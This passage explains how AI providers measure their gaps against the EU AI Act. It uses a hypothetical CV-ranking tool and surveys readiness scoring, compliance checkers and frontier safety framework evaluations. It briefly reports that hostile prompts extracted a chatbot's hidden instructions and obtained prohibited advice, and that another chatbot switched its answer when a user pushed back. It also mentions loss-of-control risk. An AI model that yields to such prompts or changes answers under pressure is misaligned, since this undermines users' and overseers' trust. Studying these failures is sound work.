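The clause only recommends that providers consider consultation, although the draft's example calls consulting workers "essential" for a recruitment system. Larkfield could therefore decide not to consult the nurses' union without a nonconformity under this clause.

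### Justifying a method of its own

Larkfield devised its own accuracy test because the Commission had cited no standard for accuracy. Clause 4.4.3 lets a provider combine cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards and its own technical solutions. A provider that uses a cited standard or a common specification records which essential requirements it has met that way.

A provider that uses any other method must list in the technical documentation each essential requirement that harmonised standards or common specifications do not fully cover, and justify its own measures with objective evidence. The same applies if a cited standard has documented restrictions that leave part of a requirement uncovered.

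Larkfield's list is long because the standards on most of the essential requirements are unfinished. It includes risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and accuracy. Under accuracy, Larkfield might argue that agreement with a panel is a reasonable measure because the hospital would otherwise rely on recruiters' judgement. The panel's members agree with each other about 93% of the time, so a target far above 90% would mostly reward the tool for copying their quirks.

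Larkfield should also state in the entry that the panel may be biased. If experienced recruiters undervalue nurses who took time out to raise children, a tool whose ratings match theirs will rate those nurses too low as well. Larkfield could hide the dates from the panel, or compare the panel's judgements with how earlier recruits performed.

CEN-CENELEC accepts evidence other than test scores. For risks to fundamental rights, verification can include consulting the people affected or the public bodies that enforce those rights, testing in real conditions, or getting a review from independent experts in several fields. If the doubt is about the panel, these methods would help Larkfield more than another thousand CVs.

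### Suppliers and planned changes

Larkfield did not make the language model in its tool, and it paid another company to label the training data. Clause 9.2 requires it to have written criteria for choosing such suppliers, a plan for monitoring them, and records showing that it verified what they delivered. As the provider, Larkfield remains responsible for outsourced work and must keep the supplied components under the control of its quality management system.

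With forty employees, Larkfield cannot supervise a large model developer. But CEN-CENELEC lets a provider distinguish controls on a supplier from controls on the product it supplies, and Larkfield can manage the latter. It can use one fixed version of the model, repeat the validation before switching to another, and ask in the contract for notice before the old version is withdrawn.

Without such terms, a supplier could update the model overnight and change the rankings while Larkfield's code stayed the same. Clause 9.3 requires providers to review unintended changes as well as planned ones, so Larkfield needs a way to detect such updates. Running the same hundred CVs through the system every morning would probably be enough.

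Systems that keep learning can change after release. The Act treats a change as a substantial modification if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment. Clause 9.3.4 of the draft describes an optional way for providers to plan changes in advance. The draft calls these "pre-determined changes".

Suppose Larkfield wants to retrain the tool every month on the panel's latest decisions. In its technical documentation, Larkfield could describe the data it will use, the expected effect on performance, the tests and limits for each new version, and how to identify which version a hospital has. It could also assess the risks there, including the cumulative effect of the changes. If each version only had to score within one point of the previous one, agreement could fall by 12 points in a year without any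 version failing. Larkfield should therefore also compare each version with the original, and keep the 85% limit for both groups.

The plan would not cover a decision to start ranking doctors, because that would change the intended purpose.

### After release

Clause 9.4 requires a provider to monitor each system from the day it goes on the market until nobody uses it. Larkfield cannot see whom the hospital interviews, so it depends on the hospital for data. In such cases, CEN-CENELEC requires the provider to include suitable monitoring duties in the instructions for use if they are needed to reduce risk.

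Larkfield asks the hospital for 400 applications each quarter and has the panel review them. Only about 160 will have a career gap, so even if true agreement is 90%, the quarterly figure could easily be four or five points off, and a single reading of 86% is weak evidence that agreement has fallen. The draft requires procedures that define a breach, which can be one event, several events over a period, a drift in performance or a departure from a set range. Larkfield decides to investigate if agreement for this group falls below 82% in one quarter or below 87% over a year.

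In the third quarter it falls to 79% because the hospital has redesigned its application form and the tool is misreading the dates. Larkfield fixes the import and asks the hospital to look again at the affected applicants. Clause 9.6 also requires Larkfield to consider what caused the problem and whether other customers have it. The cause was that nobody tested new forms, so Larkfield adds a test and later checks that it works. It must also inform the hospital and, if the tool presents a risk, the authorities.

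Some failures also count as serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment tool is most likely to cause the last of these, for example by treating career gaps in a way that unlawfully discriminates against women.

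Clause 9.5 gives a provider two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. These are upper limits, since the provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link or finds one reasonably plausible. It can send an incomplete report first.

Larkfield should take its deadlines from the law rather than the draft. activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, which reproduces the provision, shows that the 15-day limit runs from when the provider, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The draft does not give a starting point. Its list of deadlines also omits Article 73's exception to the 15-day limit for widespread infringements, which might well cover a biased recruitment tool with customers in several countries.

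It is also hard to say when Larkfield becomes "aware" of discrimination that shows up only as a pattern in quarterly figures. Unlike a death, which happens on a specific date, a gap between two groups may take months to confirm. The draft requires the provider to investigate a possible causal link, and Larkfield would be wise to record when it first suspected one.

### How Annex ZA connects the clauses to the Act

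Annex ZA is a table that matches articles of the Act with clauses of the standard. Suppose an authority doubts Larkfield's test procedures, which Article 17(1)(d) covers. The table in CEN-CENELEC's draft matches that point with clause 8.4, so the authority can request the plans and results that clause requires. CMS expects auditors and authorities to use the annex this way.

The table also shows the limits of the presumption of conformity. It matches Article 17(1)(g), on risk management, with clause 8.1, but only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. Clause 8.1 is one short paragraph, so following it proves little by itself. The table includes only one of the seven essential requirements, technical documentation, and only the first sentence of that article. Article 15 is absent, so the presumption can cover Larkfield's validation procedures but not its 87.9% figure.

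The draft's table lists Article 17(2), which makes the duties proportionate to the provider's size, as "not covered". The draft's introduction does allow a provider to take its size into account. But if Larkfield simplifies its quality management system because it has only forty employees, it will have to justify doing so without relying on the presumption of conformity.

### Why ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not enough

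ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, defines quality by the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while EN 18286 defines it by regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The hospital could be happy with Larkfield's tool because it produces a good shortlist in a minute, but an applicant who never gets an interview is not a customer and is unlikely to complain about a tool she has never seen.

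ISO/IEC 42001 is closer in subject because it covers how an organisation manages AI. Naderi and colleagues compared both standards with the duties in Article 17. The table summarises their findings, with a dash where they found no equivalent.

| Duty under Article 17 | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance strategy | — | — |
| Design, verification and validation of each system | Generic rules for making products | Rules for processes, with a choice of controls |
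| Data management | — | A choice of controls |
| Monitoring after release | — | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | — | — |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | — | — |

BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in finding gaps between standards. But CEN-CENELEC's comparison also shows no counterpart to the compliance strategy in either ISO standard, and the closest match it lists in ISO 9001 for the communication clause is a clause about customers.

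Larkfield could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by showing that it has a sensible policy for testing AI and follows it. It would still have to write an accuracy requirement for version 3.0, set a limit, test that version, assemble its technical documentation, arrange monitoring with the hospital and prepare to report serious incidents. The Act applies these duties to each high-risk system, so Larkfield would have to do most of this work again for a second high-risk tool.

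The certificate would still save some effort. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for management responsibility, planning, staff competence, document control and internal review. They also estimate that a provider with no high-risk systems could use about 47% of the clauses as they stand and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so depend on duties that such a provider does not have. Larkfield would be in this position if it dropped the ranking.

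### What the standard leaves open

EN 18286 sets no minimum accuracy. Under the draft version, Larkfield could lower its accuracy requirement from 85% to 60% and still satisfy the wording of clause 8.4, as long as it tested the tool carefully and documented everything. An assessor could object under clause 8.3, which requires someone to review whether the system requirements are adequate, but the draft gives no way to settle a disagreement about whether 60% is adequate.

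CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as one part of a wider set of standards. The technical detail is in the others, which are still drafts. For accuracy, the draft of EN 18286 refers readers to prEN 18229-2. It also lists prEN ISO/IEC 23282, which covers evaluating systems that process human language and would suit a tool that reads CVs. A separate draft, prEN 18283, covers bias, and the draft on dataset quality builds on it.

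The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, which are other documents a provider must apply to comply with a standard. This allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish EN 18286 before the other AI Act standards. Without normative references, two providers can both conform to it after testing their tools in completely different ways.

The draft requires providers such as Larkfield to keep reviewing whether their system requirements are still appropriate, and it recommends that management reviews consider new harmonised standards. Once there is a European standard on accuracy, Larkfield will have to decide whether to keep its 85% limit. If the standard uses a measure other than agreement with a panel, Larkfield may need to repeat the validation.

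## How an organisation measures its own compliance gap

In a gap assessment, an organisation goes through its legal requirements one at a time and compares each with what it can prove. Larkfield could hire a consultant to do this, but a company that assesses its own conformity has to do most of the work anyway. Suppose it begins when the engineers have verified version 3.0 against its specification but have not yet validated it on nursing applications. The usual procedure has eight steps:

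1. Fix the scope (which system, version and use) and the company's legal role.
2. List the requirements that apply.
3. Decide what evidence would satisfy each one.
4. Collect the evidence.
5. Score it.
6. Rank the gaps by the harm they could do and the time needed to close them.
7. Give each gap an owner.
8. Retest against the same criteria.

Step 3 has to come before step 4. If Larkfield gathered its documents first, it would be tempted to decide that whatever it had found was enough.

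### Scope, role and the list of requirements

A company can have different legal roles for different AI systems. Larkfield is the provider of its CV tool but only a deployer of the helpdesk chatbot it bought. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends settling the role first and then assigning a provisional risk category. One category is "uncertain", so staff can refer a system to a specialist instead of guessing. The guide also recommends checking how customers actually use a system. For example, a hospital might use a tool that Larkfield sold for hiring to rank its own nurses for promotion.

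*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tests software that reads a system's documentation and writes out the AI Act requirements that apply to it. For an open-source tool that ranks CVs, the software produced 126 requirements from 24 articles. It also looks for 44 facts that help determine a system's risk level, such as how autonomously the system acts. It could not find 38 of them in the CV tool's three documentation files.

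Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 requirements, 18 for the CV tool and 19 for a medical imaging tool. A majority found all 37 correct and complete against the wording the software cited. But the experts were not lawyers, and nobody checked whether the software had missed any requirements. In a gap assessment, a missing requirement is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, because Larkfield cannot score a requirement that is not on its list.

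The experts mostly complained about provisions that apply only in some cases. For example, a provider may test its system in real-world conditions but does not have to. If the list presents such an option as a duty, a provider that doesn't take it will wrongly record a compliance gap.

### Done, documented and shown to work

For each requirement, Larkfield writes down in advance what it would accept as proof. Most of this proof comes from records that EN 18286 requires, such as a validation plan and its results.

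AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers companies 12 spreadsheets for scoring their own compliance. They came out of a regulatory sandbox, where companies tried out the AI Act's rules under supervision. Under AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025), the company gives each suggested measure one of eight levels. L1 means the measure is neither documented nor implemented, L3 that it is only documented, L6 that it is only implemented, and L5 that it is both. L2, L4 and L7 are for work in progress, and L8 is for measures the company considers unnecessary. Larkfield's comparison of men and women would be an L6, because the engineers did it but lost the notebook that recorded it.

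None of these levels records whether a measure works. Larkfield could write a procedure requiring recruiters to review every ranking, train them to follow it, and score itself L5. If the recruiters have forty seconds per CV and accept nearly every ranking, the procedure achieves little. Larkfield would learn more by planting errors in the rankings and counting how many the recruiters correct.

| Score | Human oversight at Larkfield | What could still be wrong |
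| --- | --- | --- |
| Done | Recruiters review the rankings, but nobody keeps records | An outsider can't confirm it, and the habit may disappear when staff leave |
| Documented | Larkfield has a written review procedure | Recruiters may ignore it |
| Shown to work | Recruiters corrected 45 of 50 planted errors | Other recruiters may do worse, or the next version may make different errors |

It is better to use separate columns for whether a practice is documented and whether the company follows it than to treat them as successive stages, because either can be true without the other.

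*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for rating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It combines the quality of each safeguard and the evidence for it in a single number. An assessor rates the safeguard from 0 to 3, divides by 3 and multiplies by a factor for the evidence. The factor is 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for code, 0.85 for the developer's own test runs, 0.95 for a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and 1.00 for tests by the assessor or an independent party. A strong safeguard (rated 3) supported only by documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one (rated 2) that the assessor has tested scores 2/3 × 1.00 = 0.67.

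The order of these credits is sensible, but Naik and colleagues chose the exact values by judgement. The product also loses information, because an adequate safeguard in the code scores 0.47, almost the same as a strong one that exists only on paper, although the adequate one needs improving and the strong one needs testing. They therefore also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

### The readiness score

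Most readiness scores are weighted averages:

readiness = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Larkfield groups its requirements under ten headings and scores each as met (1), half met (0.5) or not met (0). It has met eight: quality management, risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for use, human oversight and cybersecurity. It counts the missing validation report only under validation, so that one failure doesn't lower the score twice. Monitoring is half met because Larkfield has written a plan but the hospital has not agreed to send the data.

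| | Equal weights | Weight 3 on validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight requirements met | 8 | 8 |
| Monitoring, half met | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Validation, not done | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Sum of weights | 10 | 12 |
| Readiness | 85% | 70.8% |

Larkfield cannot release the tool in either case until it finishes validation. A manager who saw only the 85% could reasonably think the tool was nearly ready and start booking customers.

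Giving validation more weight doesn't fix this. With a weight of 8, readiness would still be 50%, and no weight brings it to zero while Larkfield meets any other requirement. A longer list makes the problem worse. If Larkfield scored 126 requirements separately and failed only validation, its readiness would be 99.2%. It could also raise its readiness without doing any more work by splitting up the easy requirements. For example, dividing the instructions for use into five items, all met, would raise readiness from 85% to 89%.

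Some papers that propose such scores warn against reading too much into them. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) averages four kinds of gap with equal weights, but calls the result a "verifiable structured judgement" so that readers won't treat it as fact.

### Adding a gate

A gate is a pass-or-fail condition that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. Larkfield could set a gate that every mandatory requirement must score 1 before release. Monitoring would then fail along with validation, because a half-met requirement does not satisfy the law. The report to management would begin with "not releasable, two mandatory requirements open" and give the 85% afterwards as a rough measure of progress.

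Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a readiness index that partly prevents "averaging away a non negotiable defect". It multiplies four scores and takes the fourth root, so one bad score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. With scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20, an ordinary average gives 76 and the index gives 64. Because 64 is still high for a system with a serious weakness, the index also has hard blocks. For example, a prohibited use or missing mandatory evidence caps the score below the level needed for approval. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the index.

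The choice of gate can matter far more than the weights. Naik and colleagues rated 30 public agent projects and gave each a level from 0 to 7, with gates that could keep a project at a lower level than its score alone would give. Varying the weights, evidence credits and some other settings at random 2,000 times never changed the final level of more than one project. Relaxing the safety gate by one point changed the level of 13 projects. Larkfield's managers would therefore do better to debate what counts as a pass than whether validation should have a weight of 2 or 3.

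Gates can also be too strict. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard constraints, which stop a job-matching system from using a candidate's profile, from soft constraints, whose violations the system only logs. For example, a missing required field violates a hard constraint, while a recurring difference in how the system extracts skills from different groups can violate a soft one. The researchers warn that strict constraints could needlessly deny candidates recommendations. Larkfield has an easier choice because it can use the gate to enforce legal requirements and only log departures from non-binding recommendations.

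### Ranking the gaps and closing them

In AESIA's spreadsheets, a company also rates the difficulty of each measure as high, medium or low. The results go into an "Adaptation Plan", where the company adds deadlines and estimates the effort. The self-assessment has no column for harm, so Larkfield adds one.

| Gap | Blocks release? | Possible harm | Time to close | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
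| No validation on nursing applications | Yes | Good nurses with career gaps don't get interviews | 10 weeks | Head of engineering |
| Hospital has not agreed to send monitoring data | Yes | Errors after release go unnoticed | 4 weeks | Head of sales |
| No confidential channel for staff concerns | No | Staff keep quiet about a problem | 1 week | Office manager |

If Larkfield closed the gaps one at a time, quickest first, readiness would reach 90% after five weeks, but the tool would not be ready until week 15. The gaps have different owners, so all the work can start at once and finish in week 10. If the tool were already in use, Larkfield would also have to reduce the harm in the meantime, perhaps by having recruiters personally read every application that shows a career gap.

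The owner of each gap needs enough authority to close it. The head of sales owns the monitoring gap because closing it requires a clause in the hospital's contract, which engineers can't negotiate.

Forster and colleagues recommend turning each deficiency into a development task, then reassessing the modified system against the same criteria. Somebody other than the owner should do the retest. Larkfield should also repeat some of the tests it passed the first time, since retraining the tool to rank nurses properly could break something else.

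### Maturity models and assessment catalogues

A maturity model rates how well established a practice is. At a low level, Larkfield's engineers might test the tool irregularly. At a higher level, every team follows a written procedure. At a still higher level, the company measures how well the procedure works and improves it. ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard for rating processes, has six levels, from incomplete to innovating.

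A high maturity level, like a management certificate, is only weak evidence that the product works. Maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities (*The CASE Framework*, 2026).

The levels can also depend heavily on which records the assessor happens to see. Naik and colleagues found that none of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents that they examined reported how well assessors agreed on a level, so they measured this for their own. Three AI judges rated each of the 30 projects from a selection of its files. When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, of 22 projects, the selection of files had mostly changed too, and only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. (The developers of the model ran these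 tests themselves, without human raters.)

In 12 of the 30 projects, the judges had not seen the files they needed, so Naik and colleagues reported a range of levels. They state that a level is not evidence of legal compliance. If Larkfield's level rises between two assessments, Larkfield should check whether the assessor saw the same kinds of record both times.

An assessment catalogue is a structured set of questions, criteria and evidence requirements. Forster and colleagues describe one from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The assessor first writes a profile of what the system does, where it operates and how its parts fit together. The assessor then judges how much protection the system needs in areas such as fairness, reliability and data protection. For each area, the assessor works through objectives, criteria and measures to reach an overall judgement.

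For Larkfield, a catalogue would probably expose missing records and unclear boundaries, such as whether the software that imports the hospital's application forms is part of the tool. Completing it takes a lot of paperwork and does not establish conformity with the AI Act. Such catalogues mostly predate the European standards or come from outside the official process, so they give no presumption of conformity. Forster and colleagues also cite earlier assessments in which technical tests revealed poor performance for some groups, which documents alone might not have shown.

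### Online compliance checkers

Many websites offer a much quicker way to check compliance with the EU AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, collected 45 of these tools and chose 12 to study in detail, all open to the public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. Eight were questionnaires, including the European Commission's own, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. The researchers ran the eight questionnaires on six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They also checked which articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

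| Subject in the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 10 |
| Provider obligations | 6 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| Data governance | 5 |
| Human oversight | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Registration | 3 |

Larkfield can therefore use most of the checkers only to confirm that its tool is high-risk, which it already knows. Seven of the eight questionnaires, including the Commission's, cover none of the essential requirements. That is reasonable for a questionnaire meant only to classify systems, but a user could easily mistake one called "EU AI Act Compliance Checker" for a full check.

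The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedging word such as "may", although the figure for the CV-screening case was 49%. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 did not include a next step for the user. Some hedging is appropriate because the legal answer depends on facts the checker doesn't have. A useful report would name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer, but the reports often didn't.

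Tao and colleagues did not calculate an overall error rate, because that would have required a definitive legal answer for every case, but they did find individual errors. One questionnaire treated every use of real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies to law enforcement use in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

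In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a company that wanted a lower category could object too. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent. A company could therefore omit an awkward fact, by accident or on purpose, and receive a favourable report. Tao and colleagues recommend using the tools for a first orientation and never as evidence of compliance. They examined the tools in September 2025, so some have probably changed since.

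### Governance-as-Code

A company can also build the checks into its software. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sets out 43 criteria that a computer can test before release, at release and while the system runs. Each check passes or fails and leaves a record that names the relevant article of the Act.

| Module | Criteria | Example of a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data lineage | 7 | The model's supplier has published a machine-readable summary of its training data |
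| Output monitoring | 5 | The tone of the answers does not depend on the user's apparent age, income, origin or gender |
| Oversight | 7 | The system waits for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible |
| Robustness | 9 | The system resists enough attacks to clear a declared threshold |
| Risk registry | 8 | A change in the documents the system searches triggers a new assessment |
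| Audit logging | 7 | An assessor can search the log by article |

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems. The first was a high-risk chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day. They found eight compliance gaps. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks, and over six weeks the chatbot's rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. When Paul and Nandy tried 200 hostile prompts, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% got prohibited advice. The chatbot also framed risks differently depending on who seemed to be asking.

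The second system wrote marketing text and had four gaps. Its output had no machine-readable mark showing that AI had produced it, and its safety filter let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading. The other two gaps were untested bias in product descriptions and poor records of the training data.

The automated audit found the same 12 problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand. For the chatbot, the manual audit took 72 hours and the automated one took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. Automation therefore saved time mostly on collecting evidence, which people still had to interpret. Paul and Nandy do not report how many false alarms the checks raised.

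At least three of the four gaps in the marketing system may not be legal gaps. Paul and Nandy place them under the Act's articles on data, documentation and robustness, which apply only to high-risk systems, but classify this system as limited-risk. The company might still want to fix the problems, but ranking them as breaches of the Act would repeat the mistake that the first step of a gap assessment is supposed to prevent.

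The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which has to be turned into a number before software can check it. Paul and Nandy set the threshold at whichever is higher: a floor taken from a published benchmark or standard, or the performance the provider claims in its documentation minus the largest drop it will tolerate. If Larkfield used the same method for accuracy, with a floor of 85%, a claim of 92% and a tolerated drop of 5 points, its threshold would be 87%. If it claimed only 80%, the threshold would be the 85% floor. Larkfield can't lower the floor by claiming less, but for ranking nurses it would probably have to choose the floor itself too.

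Paul and Nandy admit that their thresholds rest on expert judgement and that the "failures" are gaps relative to their own reading of the Act. Interpretation can change how large a gap appears. For example, the chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of the 12,000 daily answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. That phrase can reasonably be read in two ways. Catching at least one bad answer when 5% are bad takes 59 random answers, so the staff were only slightly short. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points takes about 370.

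The checks can still be useful, since any company that turns "appropriate" into a number has to make the same kind of choice. Paul and Nandy store each threshold with its source, so a regulator can find the number and dispute it. But the agreement with the manual audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a court could reject both results if the auditors read the Act in the same way as Paul and Nandy.

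Staff may also trust a row of green ticks more than a lawyer's memo, even when both rest on the same guess. The 43 criteria leave out quality management, the conformity assessment procedure and registration, and they assume the company has already classified its system correctly. Larkfield could therefore pass all of them and still be unable to sell its tool legally.

### Sources of error

The people who score a system are often the ones who built it and want to release it. They can easily raise the score by marking a difficult measure as unnecessary. If Larkfield did this with validation and removed it from the formula, readiness would rise from 85% to 94%. Someone outside the project should therefore approve every such exclusion.

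A second scorer adds little assurance when nearly all the marks are high. In the study of generated requirements, any two experts agreed on whether a mark should be high or low more than 90% of the time, but Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues point out that the high marks alone would produce about that much agreement. An AI judge matched the majority on correctness and completeness for all 37 requirements, but a judge that gave everything top marks would have done the same. Larkfield could test its scorers by including a few requirements that it knows it hasn't met.

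Companies also write documents specifically for the assessment. A new policy may describe what staff have done for years, but it is poor evidence that they did it. In Naik and colleagues' study, 22 agent projects passed the gate for basic requirements, and 20 of those relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. Requiring evidence from the code for nearly all gate requirements would have lowered the level of 12 of the 30 projects. Test logs are much harder to produce retroactively, so an assessor at Larkfield could instead ask for the logs from a random week last spring.

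A checklist or its scoring rules can change while an organisation is using them. AESIA says it will revise its checklists as standards develop and to reflect the 2026 amendments. Naik and colleagues changed their scoring rules after seeing the first results, mainly in how they treated missing evidence. With the same ratings, the change raised the number of projects at level 0 from none to nine, and lowered the number at level 1 from 26 to 20 and at level 2 from four to one. A company that compared its scores from before and after such a change could mistakenly think its safeguards had got worse. When a checklist changes, Larkfield should score the same evidence under both versions before drawing conclusions about progress.

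Changes in the law have a similar effect. Paul and Nandy assumed that the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026 and counted three of their findings as grounds for a penalty. Two of the three concern high-risk duties that now begin in December 2027 for the chatbot's category, so the company has more time to fix the same problems.

Suppliers may fail to provide evidence for commercial reasons, or because they never collected it. In the chatbot case, a contractor with no documented quality process had supplied a third of the 42,000 examples used to adapt the model. The model's supplier had published the required summary of its training data, so that check passed. But the check only tests whether a machine-readable summary exists, so a vague or inaccurate one would also pass.

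Suppose Larkfield's model supplier refuses to share its security test results, and Larkfield can no longer tell whether it meets the cybersecurity requirement. Readiness is 75% if it doesn't meet the requirement and 85% if it does, so Larkfield should report that range and keep the gate closed, as Bousetouane recommends when mandatory evidence is missing. The AI Act requires Larkfield and the supplier to agree in writing on the help Larkfield needs. If the supplier still refuses, Larkfield can run its own attacks on the finished tool and record the results, but it may have to find another model.

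## What outside studies have found about the size of the gap

Unlike Larkfield, which can look at its own test logs, outside researchers usually have to estimate the gap from what companies publish or from news reports of system failures. The most detailed estimates concern the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a written policy on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

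### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. When SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compared the frameworks, twelve companies had published one and six had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

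A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers each scored part of the criteria, and two others reviewed every score. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see why it lost marks.

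The criteria have different weights within four groups, and the groups count equally.

| Company | Identifying risks | Setting limits and analysing risks | Safeguards and monitoring | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
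| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

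No company reached 50% in any of the four groups, so no choice of weights could raise a company's overall score above 50%. The ranking is more sensitive to the weights. Without the governance scores, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

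Some of the lowest scores were for things that almost no company had promised at all:

- Nine companies scored 0%, and the rest at most 10%, on having a process to discover kinds of risk that are not already on their list.
- All twelve scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.
- None scored above 10% on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that get through.
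- The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions and that people can't reliably stop.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. xAI came closer than most to a numerical definition, setting a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But defining acceptable risk requires a probability as well as a level of harm, and no company stated how likely such an event could be before it would hold a model back.

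### What a score of 34% means

The bottom row of the table shows that an imaginary company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would reach 75% in governance, where good practices exist but are scattered across companies. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, and OpenAI has a board committee that can review its leadership's decisions. The imaginary company would score only 39% for setting limits and analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt known practices in governance, whereas in risk analysis the practices may not exist yet.

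This interpretation is plausible, but 54% is probably a little too high. It uses the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion, so it reflects generous marking as well as good practice. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five companies that the researchers regard as leading in capabilities. A company with less capable models can more easily promise an annual external audit or a strict limit, because the promise is less likely to delay a product.

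The percentages also depend on the choice of benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational. Some of the researchers also co-wrote the paper that supplied the criteria. Anthropic's score of 34% is about a third of the marks available in this scheme, and does not measure how close the company is to safety or how many of its legal duties it meets.

Public documents can understate what a company does. In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to find new kinds of harm, but the researchers gave no credit for work outside the framework because the company might have stopped doing it. Documents can also overstate what a company does. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. The scoring also rewards having a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could score well for a clear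 danger threshold that it had set far too high.

Comparing two versions of the same document avoids some of these problems. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside testers attack its safeguards. The August version omits that commitment and changes "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's older framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, while the newer one refers only to a substantial acceleration. Neither company explained the changes clearly, according to Stelling and colleagues. The companies' internal practices may not have changed, but outsiders now have fewer specifics to hold them to.

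Companies have arguments for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published long explanations. That revision came too late for the study to include, so the study's 34% for Anthropic applies to a policy the company has since replaced.

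### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five returned.

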